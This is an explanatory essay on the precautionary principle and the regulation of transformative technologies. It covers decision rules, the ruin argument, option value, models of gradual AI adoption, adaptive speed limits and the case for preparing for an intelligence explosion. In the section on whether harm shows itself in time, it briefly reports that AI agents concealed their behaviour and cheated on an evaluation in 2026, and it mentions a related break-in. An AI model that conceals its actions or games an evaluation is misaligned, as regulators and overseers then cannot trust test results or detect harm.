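Maximin can be absurdly cautious. If the −1000 were 4, it would still favour restricting, giving up a possible gain of 90 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Steel notes that some writers have based precaution on a different rule, minimax regret, which is to minimise the largest possible shortfall from the best available result. "Avoid the worst" can mean either rule, and the two can conflict. Both favour restricting in the original table, but with the 4, minimax regret favours adopting, because adopting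 can fall short by only 1 and restricting by 90.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people use maximin only in limited circumstances, an idea he developed from the work of John Rawls. In Steel's summary, there are four conditions:

1. People know nothing about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
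4. Every alternative to the precaution might lead to catastrophe.

The original table meets the conditions on prevention and alternatives, and it meets the condition on probabilities if the government has no idea what *p* is. The condition on what people give up for precaution is the difficult one. A rich country might easily forgo 90 units of extra convenience, but not if those units stand for a cure for a common disease. Steel objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is so easy that nearly any sensible rule would give the same answer, which leaves people without guidance when precaution means giving up a lot. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and uses the varied precautions that navigators take as a better model.

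Governments also usually know something. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) discusses methods for people who can narrow a probability to a range. With one of them, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), people work out each option's lowest expected value across that range and choose the option for which it is highest. If the evidence puts *p* anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, the lowest expected value of adopting is −120 and that of restricting is 9, so the government restricts. If further research narrows the range to between 1 and 6 per cent, the lowest values are 34 and 9.7, so it adopts. Ignorance is a reason for caution here, but evidence can override it. The method's weakness is that an official who wants a restriction can usually find a reason to widen the range.

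Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Someone who treats a known 5 per cent chance of danger as though it were 10 per cent would value adopting at −10 and restricting at 9.5, and so would restrict despite knowing the probability. If so, research that only makes a probability more precise need not weaken the case for caution, and the severity of the harm would matter more than how little anyone knows about its likelihood.

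### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base precaution on what happens when people take a risk repeatedly. They define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, like that of a gambler who loses everything. In the earlier example of 100 independent trials, each with a 1 per cent risk of ruin, the overall chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. If the risk per trial is only one in ten thousand, the overall chance still passes 50 per cent after about 6,900 trials.

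Someone could truthfully defend any one of these risks as small, but the same defence would apply equally well to each risk that followed. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

That conclusion holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. When people in that example learned enough from each trial, their chance of survival was about 82 per cent and would stay close to that however long they continued. The argument therefore applies best where survivors learn little about how to avoid ruin.

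Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as infinitely harmful, so that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But the same reasoning would rule out restricting a technology if the restriction also carried a tiny chance of ruin. Both options would then have infinite expected harm, so the calculation could not rank them. People would have to ask which option makes ruin more likely, which requires the probabilities that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. This reply helps more with familiar activities than with the side effects of a new policy.

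The argument applies only to harm that can spread through a whole system and that nobody can reverse. The harm must also have a fat tail, meaning that a single extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has a fat tail, because one person can hold more of it than two billion others combined. Body weight doesn't, since no person can weigh as much as ten average adults.

By these criteria, Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination and the limited use of antibiotics. They also exempt small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do local damage and scientists have studied the risks extensively, but they would apply precaution to nuclear power on a very large scale. They clearly apply it to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild relatives, and because modified varieties already made up almost 90 per cent of American corn in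 2014.

The classification of crops is the least convincing part. Whether a modified crop could ruin the world's food supply is a question about plants and ecosystems, which probability theory cannot answer. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the objection that they are not biologists by pointing out that nobody needs carpentry to calculate the odds at roulette, but a gambler can do this only because the number of slots on the wheel is known. An engineered virus that spreads between people fits the argument much better, because biologists already know how infection spreads. A powerful AI model that anyone can copy meets the condition about spreading, but whether it could cause ruin depends on what it can do.

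The ruin argument is compatible with much trial and error. Taleb and colleagues want people to experiment where mistakes remain local, and to build barriers that keep them local. They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention against it, since the intervention may create its own systemic risk.

### Caution carries risks too

Sunstein generalizes that last concern into an objection to the strong precautionary principle, which he says leads "in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. For example, a government that bans nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which damages people's lungs and the climate. The rule that justified the ban would then also forbid it.

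Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than gains they miss out on, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves. Countries are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein attributes such differences partly to social influence and peer pressure.

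In defence of precaution, Stirling (2016) argues in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* that people should apply it equally to every option, including doing nothing. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* argues that because climate change makes inaction dangerous, a rule that blocks new energy technologies and so preserves existing ones may not be cautious at all. These replies correct a common bias towards the status quo, but they also concede much of Sunstein's point, because a regulator who compares every option is looking at all the risks together, as he wanted.

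Steel tries to preserve more of the principle. He rejects the suggestion that regulators should ignore side effects outside the immediate problem. A doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery may prevent an infection, but doctors who always do so may breed resistant bacteria, and a sensible policy has to consider both. He also thinks a minimum standard of evidence cannot solve the problem alone, because a precaution's side effects may meet it too.

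Steel's own answer is proportionality, the idea that a response should match how plausible and severe the threat is. He divides it into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

In the nuclear example, suppose a government bans any activity for which there is scientific evidence of serious, irreversible harm. If there is such evidence about burning the extra coal, the ban on nuclear power fails the consistency test. Stricter reactor inspections might pass, because they would reduce the danger without causing a comparable one. If two inspection schemes both pass, the government should pick the cheaper one. Steel adds that uncertainty about which is cheaper should not be used to justify endless delay.

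This answers the charge that precaution forbids everything, but it doesn't settle every choice, because someone still has to set the thresholds for harm and evidence. If officials demand more evidence about the coal than anyone has, the ban passes Steel's test again. The test works well only if officials look as hard for the side effects of their own policy as for the dangers of the technology.

### Can precaution allow trade-offs?

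Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made a more formal attack. Peterson argued that no version of the principle can guide decisions that might end in a fatal outcome without breaking some other reasonable rule of choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems:

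- **Precaution:** if two possible catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely, people should prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to cause one.
- **Trade-offs:** a change in the odds of ordinary outcomes can exactly balance some non-negligible change in the odds of catastrophe.
- **Ordering:** people can rank all their options consistently.
- **Dominance:** people should never prefer an option if another does at least as well whatever happens.

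No one can satisfy all four premises at once. Stewart later showed that the conflict is between the premises about precaution and trade-offs, because they still contradict each other when the other two are dropped and the trade-off premise is made much weaker.

Suppose two dams could each collapse, supply a little power or supply a lot. Dam A has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and will probably supply a little power. Dam B has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing and will probably supply a lot. If 2 per cent counts as sufficiently more likely than 1 per cent, this form of precaution rules out Dam B, however useful the power would be. Anyone who thinks the extra power could make Dam B acceptable therefore rejects this form of precaution.

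Boyer-Kassem defends precaution by rejecting the premises of Peterson's theorem. He argues that calling an outcome catastrophic means that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it, so supporters of precaution never accepted the premise about trade-offs. The theorem also requires people to know all the possible outcomes, but some of the cases in which precaution matters most are surprises, such as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer. Stewart replies that a list of outcomes can be vague and open to revision, and doubts that anyone could apply the precautionary principle without one.

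Refusing all trade-offs would mean giving up benefits such as electricity, transport and medicine, for which most people accept slightly higher chances of serious accidents. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves further results showing how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The theorems still allow precaution for people who reject such trade-offs entirely, but few governments could do that.

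A less absolute version can avoid the conflict by using the two kinds of reasoning in turn. Stewart suggests that people first keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability the evidence allows, and then use Γ-maximin to choose among them. In the example of the new technology, both options pass the first step when *p* could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, and the government then restricts. When the range is 1 to 6 per cent, only adopting remains. Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and then weigh benefits. Stewart's version is easier to reconcile with ordinary policymaking, because it relies on caution only when the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

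### When the effects of caution are unknown too

So far, each side has assumed that people can identify the main effects of a precaution, but some philosophers doubt this. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, unaware that Hitler will be among her distant descendants. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the inability to tell whether an act's total consequences will be good or bad. Stewart gives the current example of slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in the lives of millions.

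Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguished simple cases from complex ones. The bandit's case is simple because he has no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great benefactor, so he can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out and act on the ones he can foresee. In a complex case, people have specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Restricting a powerful technology is usually a complex case, since it may give regulators time to prepare, but it may also help a less careful country take the lead or leave doctors without a tool they need in the next pandemic.

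Unawareness makes the problem worse, because there are some consequences nobody has thought of. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine how a rational person should reason when she suspects her list of possibilities is incomplete. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that, because of unawareness, people who care impartially about all consequences have no basis for judging one option better overall than another.

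Worst-case reasoning has the same problem. In the original table, the worst result of restricting was 5. If restricting might also lead to extinction in some way nobody has foreseen, both options have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Ignorance is therefore not a reason for caution when it applies equally to both options.

Ignorance can favour caution if people know less about one option than the other. Taleb and colleagues would say this is usually the case, because the existing system has a long record of survival and the new technology has none. That is a fair reason to avoid disturbing a stable system, but a weaker one when the system is already changing, as the climate is. Restricting a technology may also be easier to reverse than releasing it, which would give restriction an advantage even if its effects are uncertain.

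Cluelessness is no better as an argument for going ahead, since the long-run benefits of a technology are as hard to foresee as the long-run harms of restricting it. Governments still have to choose, and they can base the choice only on differences they can identify. If biologists can explain how an engineered virus would spread, and nobody can describe a comparable danger in banning its release, a government has good reason to ban it, but that reason comes from what the biologists know about the virus rather than from ignorance alone.

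## The case for taking irreversible steps slowly while evidence comes in

A government that knows little about a technology today may know more next year, which gives it a reason to delay irreversible steps even if it weighs gains and losses equally and doesn't especially fear catastrophe. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

### What waiting is worth

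Two 1974 papers established the case for taking irreversible steps slowly. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government can wait ten years and still build the road, but it cannot get the old forest back after building it. Planners who rely only on today's average forecast overlook this difference, so they take irreversible steps too often.

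Suppose adopting a new technology earns 10 in the first year. After that, there is an 80 per cent chance that it is safe and earns 50, and a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful and loses 150. If nobody can reverse the decision, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 20 on average. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour adoption because this is more than zero. But if a year of testing would settle whether the technology is safe, a government could wait, give up the first 10, and adopt only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average.

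The result depends on both irreversibility and learning:

| | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is irreversible, and waiting gives the answer | 20 | 40 |
| Adoption is reversible, and the answer comes in time | 50 | 40 |
| Adoption is irreversible, and waiting teaches nothing | 20 | 10 |

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and a government can have good reason to wait without being certain that testing will reveal harm or that adoption is irreversible. If testing reveals harm with probability *s*, waiting is worth 10 + 30*s*, which beats adopting now when *s* is more than one third. If testing is perfect but adoption is irreversible with probability *η*, adopting now is worth 50 − 30*η*, and waiting is better when *η* is more than one third.

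Taking an irreversible step now may still be right. If the probability of harm were 5 per cent, adopting now would be worth 50 and waiting 47.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress this point while correcting a critic who had confused the value of learning with the total advantage of waiting. They measure the value of learning by comparing waiting with and without new information. This value is 40 − 10 = 30 when the probability of harm is 20 per cent, and 7.5 when it is 5 per cent, which doesn't make up for the lost first year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* favours comparing waiting with the best immediate choice, which gives 40 − 20 = 20 in the original example.

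Economists have few estimates of how much waiting for evidence matters in practice, and those estimates differ. The OECD describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where the value of keeping options open justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that the cost of committing immediately, instead of after another year of learning, was more than three quarters of what people would pay for the improvement.

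*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to exchange income now for income later. For example, a poor country may need the first year's income too badly to give it up.

Restrictions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a pollution policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and expected benefits of $2.5 billion. In ten years people will learn whether the pollution does 50 per cent less harm than they now expect or 50 per cent more. If 2 per cent of the pollution disappears each year, waiting is better than acting now by about $87 million, because the policy may turn out to be unnecessary. If only 1 per cent disappears each year, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by about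 $162 million.

A ban on a technology may also close firms and scatter teams of engineers that would be hard to reassemble. Anyone who uses option value to argue for restricting a technology therefore has to show that lifting the restriction later would be easier than withdrawing the technology.

### A model of gradual adoption

Governments usually have options between adopting a technology everywhere and adopting it nowhere. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have seriously harmful uses across the economy. Society would then want to abandon it, but some sectors that had switched could not go back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable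 to give up AI chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at an average rate of *λ* (lambda) per year, so every year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one. The probability of an eventual disaster, *μ* (mu), falls according to Bayes's rule for updating beliefs:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

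If the starting probability is 20 per cent and *λ* = 0.1, meaning that a coming disaster takes ten years to arrive on average, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after ten years without a disaster and 3 per cent after twenty.

A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the loss it can expect from being unable to switch back:

*αQ*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

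Here *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are their growth rates. *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector, *δ* measures how much damage it does after a disaster, and *η* is the probability that the sector cannot go back. The discount rate *ρ* is the yearly rate at which society marks down future gains and losses.

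Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and grows by 1 per cent a year, while the new one has a quality of 1.2 and grows by 3 per cent. Let *α* = 1, *δ* = 2, *η* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.05. Switching gains the sector 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 a year. If a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck, it has two losses:

- It loses the output of the old technology, which is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25 in today's terms.
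- It suffers damage of 2.4 a year while producing only 1.2. This net harm of 1.2 a year grows by 3 per cent annually, so it is worth 1.2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 60.

The total loss is 85. At the start, the yearly probability that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.85 a year. This is more than four times the gain, so the sector should wait. If both qualities are held fixed for simplicity, the expected loss equals the gain when *μ* has fallen to about 4.7 per cent, which takes about 16 years.

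Sectors in which the technology could do less damage should switch sooner, so adoption spreads gradually through the economy. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year. They took the growth rate from a consulting firm's forecast and based the assumed 20 per cent chance of disaster loosely on a survey of AI experts. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right values, so the 40 years should not be read as a forecast or a recommended timetable.

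Private firms would switch sooner, because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, a firm that would pay for half the damage would switch after less than three years, while society would want it to wait 16. A tax could remove this difference by charging the firm for the expected damage to everyone else. In the example, the tax would start at 0.6 a year and fall to about 0.14 by the time society wanted the firm to switch.

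But a regulator would need to know a lot about each sector to set separate taxes. A single tax would be simpler, but it could not change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Spreading disinformation may be very profitable for a social media company and very bad for a democracy, so the most dangerous use might come first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

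### Why faster growth can mean a longer wait

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that society should often adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster. In the worked example, raising the new technology's growth rate from 3 to 4 per cent lengthens the wait from about 16 years to 22:

| Yearly growth of the new technology | Loss if the sector is stuck | Probability of disaster at which it should switch | Wait |
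|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 85 | 4.7 per cent | 16 years |
| 4 per cent | 145 | 2.8 per cent | 22 years |
| 4.9 per cent | 1,225 | 0.3 per cent | 43 years |

Faster growth makes it much worse for a sector to be stuck with a harmful technology, because the damage is proportional to the technology's quality and rises each year as the technology improves. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the technology's total benefit lies far in the future. A country that adopts ten years late misses only the first ten years of gains, which are the smallest.

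In the table, the qualities of the two technologies stay fixed while the sector waits. In reality the new technology would pull further ahead of the old one, so waiting would mean giving up more benefits. Accounting for this growth shortens the waits in the first two rows to about 9 and 12 years, but the faster technology still has the longer wait. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can speed up adoption at first, but beyond some point always slows adoption down.

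The result also requires large damage that grows with the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make explicit in the summary of the published version. If the damage stayed at 2.4 a year however good the technology became, the order would reverse:

| Yearly growth of the new technology | Wait if damage grows with quality | Wait if damage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 16 years | 4 years |
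| 4 per cent | 22 years | 2 years |

With fixed damage, a fast-growing technology eventually produces enough to outweigh the harm, so being stuck with it is less serious.

Which of these assumptions fits AI depends on the kind of harm. Harm from deliberate misuse probably grows with capability, because a better model can write more persuasive disinformation or more effective malware. But it can also find and repair the flaws that malware exploits. Other harms may shrink as the technology improves. For example, a more accurate medical program makes fewer wrong diagnoses. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption may become the better policy if regulation or anything else can prevent misuse. The claim that faster progress calls for slower adoption is therefore strongest for dangers that grow faster than people's defences.

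### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology only as time passes, which economists call learning by waiting. People can also learn by using a technology or scaling it up, which is learning by doing. A drug that harms one patient in 100,000 will probably harm nobody in a trial of 1,000 people, however long the trial lasts. If 300,000 people take it, the chance of at least one case is about 95 per cent. But if the harm takes five years to appear, treating more people will not reveal it any sooner.

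*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and its incentive to expand is stronger than society's because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

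One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly she would expand the technology herself, given the evidence available to her, and makes that path a ceiling. The firm may expand more slowly without paying anything. For example, a regulator might allow 10,000 self-driving cars in the first year. If a year of driving revealed nothing worrying, she could allow 50,000 in the second, and if it revealed a dangerous fault, she could leave the ceiling where it was. Because expansion is irreversible in the model, bad news can stop further growth but cannot remove the cars already on the road.

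The first theorem shows that the speed limit guarantees society at least as good an average result as the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology herself. This holds whatever extra information the firm has, and however much keener on the technology it is than society. No other system of caps or taxes can guarantee more, because the firm may have no extra information, and then nobody can improve on the regulator's own best path.

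The harder part of the proof deals with firms that know more than the regulator and stop below the ceiling. Suppose a further expansion would gain society 100 if the technology is good and lose it 100 if it is bad, and the firm counts only half of the loss. Expanding would be better for society if the probability that the technology is good were above one half, but the firm would expand if it were above one third. A firm that stops voluntarily must therefore think the probability is one third or less, and on that information stopping is also better for society. The regulator can let such a firm go slowly without knowing its reasons.

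The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the policy. A government may announce a strict rule and later want to change it, and firms that expect this may not take the rule seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when a technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that avoids this problem while offering the best worst-case guarantee. Other policies can offer the same guarantee, for example by adding taxes and payments below the same ceiling, but at some point the regulator would have reason to rewrite them.

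Neither theorem shows that the ceiling should be low. A regulator who is confident that a technology is safe might set it so high that no firm reaches it. Setting it also requires a starting probability that the technology is good and an estimate of what is at stake, and people lack both under deep uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the limits should be or who should decide. With hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

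The theorems also assume that firms are always too eager to expand. A company liable for all the harm from a new vaccine, but earning only a small part of its benefit to society, might expand too slowly, and a ceiling would not speed it up.

### Does harm show itself in time?

Gradual adoption works only if the evidence arrives before the irreversible step. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that every year without visible harm is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence if the harm could not yet have appeared. Suppose nothing could have gone visibly wrong during the 16 years in the worked example. A regulator who treated the absence of harm as evidence of safety would believe that the probability of disaster had fallen to 4.7 per cent when it was still 20 per cent. She would then approve the technology while its expected yearly loss was still more than four times its gain.

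People drove cars for a long time before anyone connected exhaust with smog. With AI, an absence of known harm can be harder to interpret, because a system may conceal what it does, as OpenAI's agents did when they cheated on an evaluation in 2026. Before treating such an absence as evidence of safety, a regulator should therefore ask what signs a harmful technology would have produced by then, and whether anyone could have seen them.

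Koh and Sanguanmoo's model handles this better because it allows for harms that appear only after enough time at a large enough scale. A regulator who knew that a side effect took five years to appear would not raise the ceiling just because the first year went well. But she has to know roughly how such delays work, and she is least likely to know this about a new kind of harm.

### Does learning need deployment?

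People also learn little by waiting if they can discover a technology's harms only by using it. Gans (2024) makes this the main objection to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He says their model relies on "lab learning", in which evidence arrives over time even if nobody adopts the technology. In his own model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so it is zero if nobody has.

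Suppose full adoption of a technology earns 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and also does 30 of damage in each period. Adoption then loses 0.5 per period on average, so a government that could learn nothing would reject it. But if adoption is reversible and one period of full adoption reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, the government should try it everywhere. It expects to lose 0.5 in the first period, and can then keep the technology only if it is safe. The second period is therefore worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 on average, for an expected overall gain of 6.

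If adopting the technology is irreversible, adopting it everywhere at once would lose 1 on average over the two periods. But the government can adopt it in about 46 per cent of the economy and extend it to the rest only if no harm appears. This has an expected value of about 1, so a partial trial is better than full adoption or none.

Learning by doing can favour caution as well as speed. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic government more cautious and may persuade a pessimistic one to try the technology. When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn encourages both to adopt sooner.

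When economists debated a version of this question in the 1980s, Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development was stronger if people could learn only by developing land. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the coast of California. But they thought the main uncertainty was usually about environmental harm or the value of what development would destroy. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the forest where they grow.

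Another question is how much development people need in order to learn. If a few wells reveal nearly as much as a hundred, the need to learn justifies only the few. It therefore matters that Gans assumes the chance of noticing harm rises in direct proportion to adoption. A common fault may show up among the first thousand users, in which case a wider release exposes more people without adding much knowledge. But a harm that depends on how millions of people respond to one another may not appear in a small trial. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread.

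AI probably has harms of both kinds. Developers can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon before releasing it to the public, but they cannot learn in a laboratory how a generation of students will respond to having it. Gans himself says that testing before release works well for drugs and building codes, and suggests that making such tests more accurate may be an inexpensive way to learn.

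Stronger AI models may make safety research more productive, which could be a reason to delay a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to do safety research with pausing later, when stronger models could help. Pausing later is better only if the stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have lost some of its value by then. Even then, pausing early may be better, because waiting leaves people without the protection the research would provide and a pause with stronger models may itself be more dangerous. If research is equally productive at both times and its results remain useful, pausing early is better.

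### Can a regulator enforce a cap?

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm that exceeds the ceiling faces an infinite penalty, so no firm ever does. Real regulators have to detect and punish violations. The temptation to exceed the ceiling could be strong. In the worked example, a firm that pays for half the damage would want to adopt more than 13 years before society is ready. If a rival country ignores the ceiling, domestic firms will also press the regulator to lift it.

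She also has to decide what to measure. A carmaker's output is easy to count, but the scale of an AI system could mean its number of users, the computing power used to train it, or what it can do. A limit on users would not cover a company that uses a powerful model only internally. It also would not have applied to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

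When a technology can be measured, the earlier calculations of response times give a rough way to limit its growth. If people need a year to notice and correct a fault, and society can tolerate twice as many faulty machines by then, the number of machines could be allowed to double once a year. If they need three years, it could be allowed to double only once every three years. Faster monitoring and correction would therefore justify a higher limit, which gives firms that want to expand a reason to help pay for them.

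A regulator could instead let firms choose their own pace and make them pay for any harm they cause. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that this often works better than banning a technology in advance, because firms take possible harm into account without the regulator having to predict it. A ban may also stop research that would have made the technology good enough to justify its harms. Gans gives two examples of governments acting after the damage was known. Regulation helped replace leaded petrol with unleaded, and ozone-damaging refrigerants with alternatives that were at first more expensive.

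But firms in that model can change technologies freely in every period, and the harm is never enormous compared with the benefits. Liability is less useful when the harm is irreversible or costs far more than the responsible company owns. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $10 billion. This makes the case for capping the few uses that could do such damage stronger than the case for slowing down the rest.

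## The case for preparing before change outruns correction

A regulator can cap a dangerous use of a technology only if she already has the necessary legal power, staff and measurements. Legislators may take years to provide these. If the technology changes faster than that, legislators have to start before they have the evidence that would normally persuade them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the non-profit Forethought, make the fullest case for starting this early in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

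### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI takes over much of the work of research and so speeds up science and technology, including AI itself. Their argument depends on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the computing power needed to run an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such models grows about 2.5-fold. The amount of research that AI could do therefore grows about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research while AI does only a small share of it. But if AI's contribution ever equalled that of all human researchers, the combined total would be about 13 times larger a year later.

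Thirteen times the effort would not produce thirteen times the discoveries, and progress would be slower in fields that depend on lengthy or expensive experiments, such as drug development. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think advanced AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A substantial chance of this is enough to support the case for preparing.

To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

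Faster technological change is dangerous if human decision-making doesn't speed up with it. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. But at our current speed of thought, a tenfold speed-up in technology would be like living through a century at the ordinary pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American regulators, who met to consider emergency approval of a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after its makers announced the trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice of the meeting. During an intelligence explosion, a month's delay would cover ten months of technological change at the old pace.

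Slow institutions do the most damage when decisions are hard to reverse. For example, if a small group uses AI to seize control of a country, it is unlikely to hold an election that could remove it. Decisions about who may claim resources in space and what rights to give AI systems that might be conscious are also hard to reverse.

### What can wait for better AI

If AI becomes capable enough, people could leave these problems for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point in spending heavily to search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But people should prepare now if a problem will arrive before AI can help, or if the best opportunity to deal with it will have passed by then.

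An attempt to seize power could come early, because people might succeed with only moderately capable AI, and if they did, they would control any superintelligence that followed. Other work takes too long to leave until later, since countries may need years to negotiate a treaty. Politicians and chief executives also often stay in their posts for years, so the people in charge at the critical time may already be in place.

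Some opportunities disappear because early decisions set precedents. Countries are now developing norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement had lasted nearly 60 years. Bad precedents can last as long as good ones, which is a reason to take early agreements seriously and give them review dates.

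Some bargains between rivals are also possible only before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power and resources if it develops superintelligence first. They argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. This is true if extra resources matter less to a country the more it already has. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Once a country has won, it already has everything, so it has no reason to offer a deal.

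The bargain also depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win. With the same square-root values, a country that puts its chance of winning at *p* will accept any share above *p*². Two countries that each expect a 50 per cent chance will accept anything over 25 per cent, so many divisions would satisfy both. If both are overconfident and expect an 80 per cent chance, each will demand more than 64 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. They would also need a credible way to hold the winner to its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is very challenging, though they hope AI itself could help.

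### Preparing for what nobody foresees

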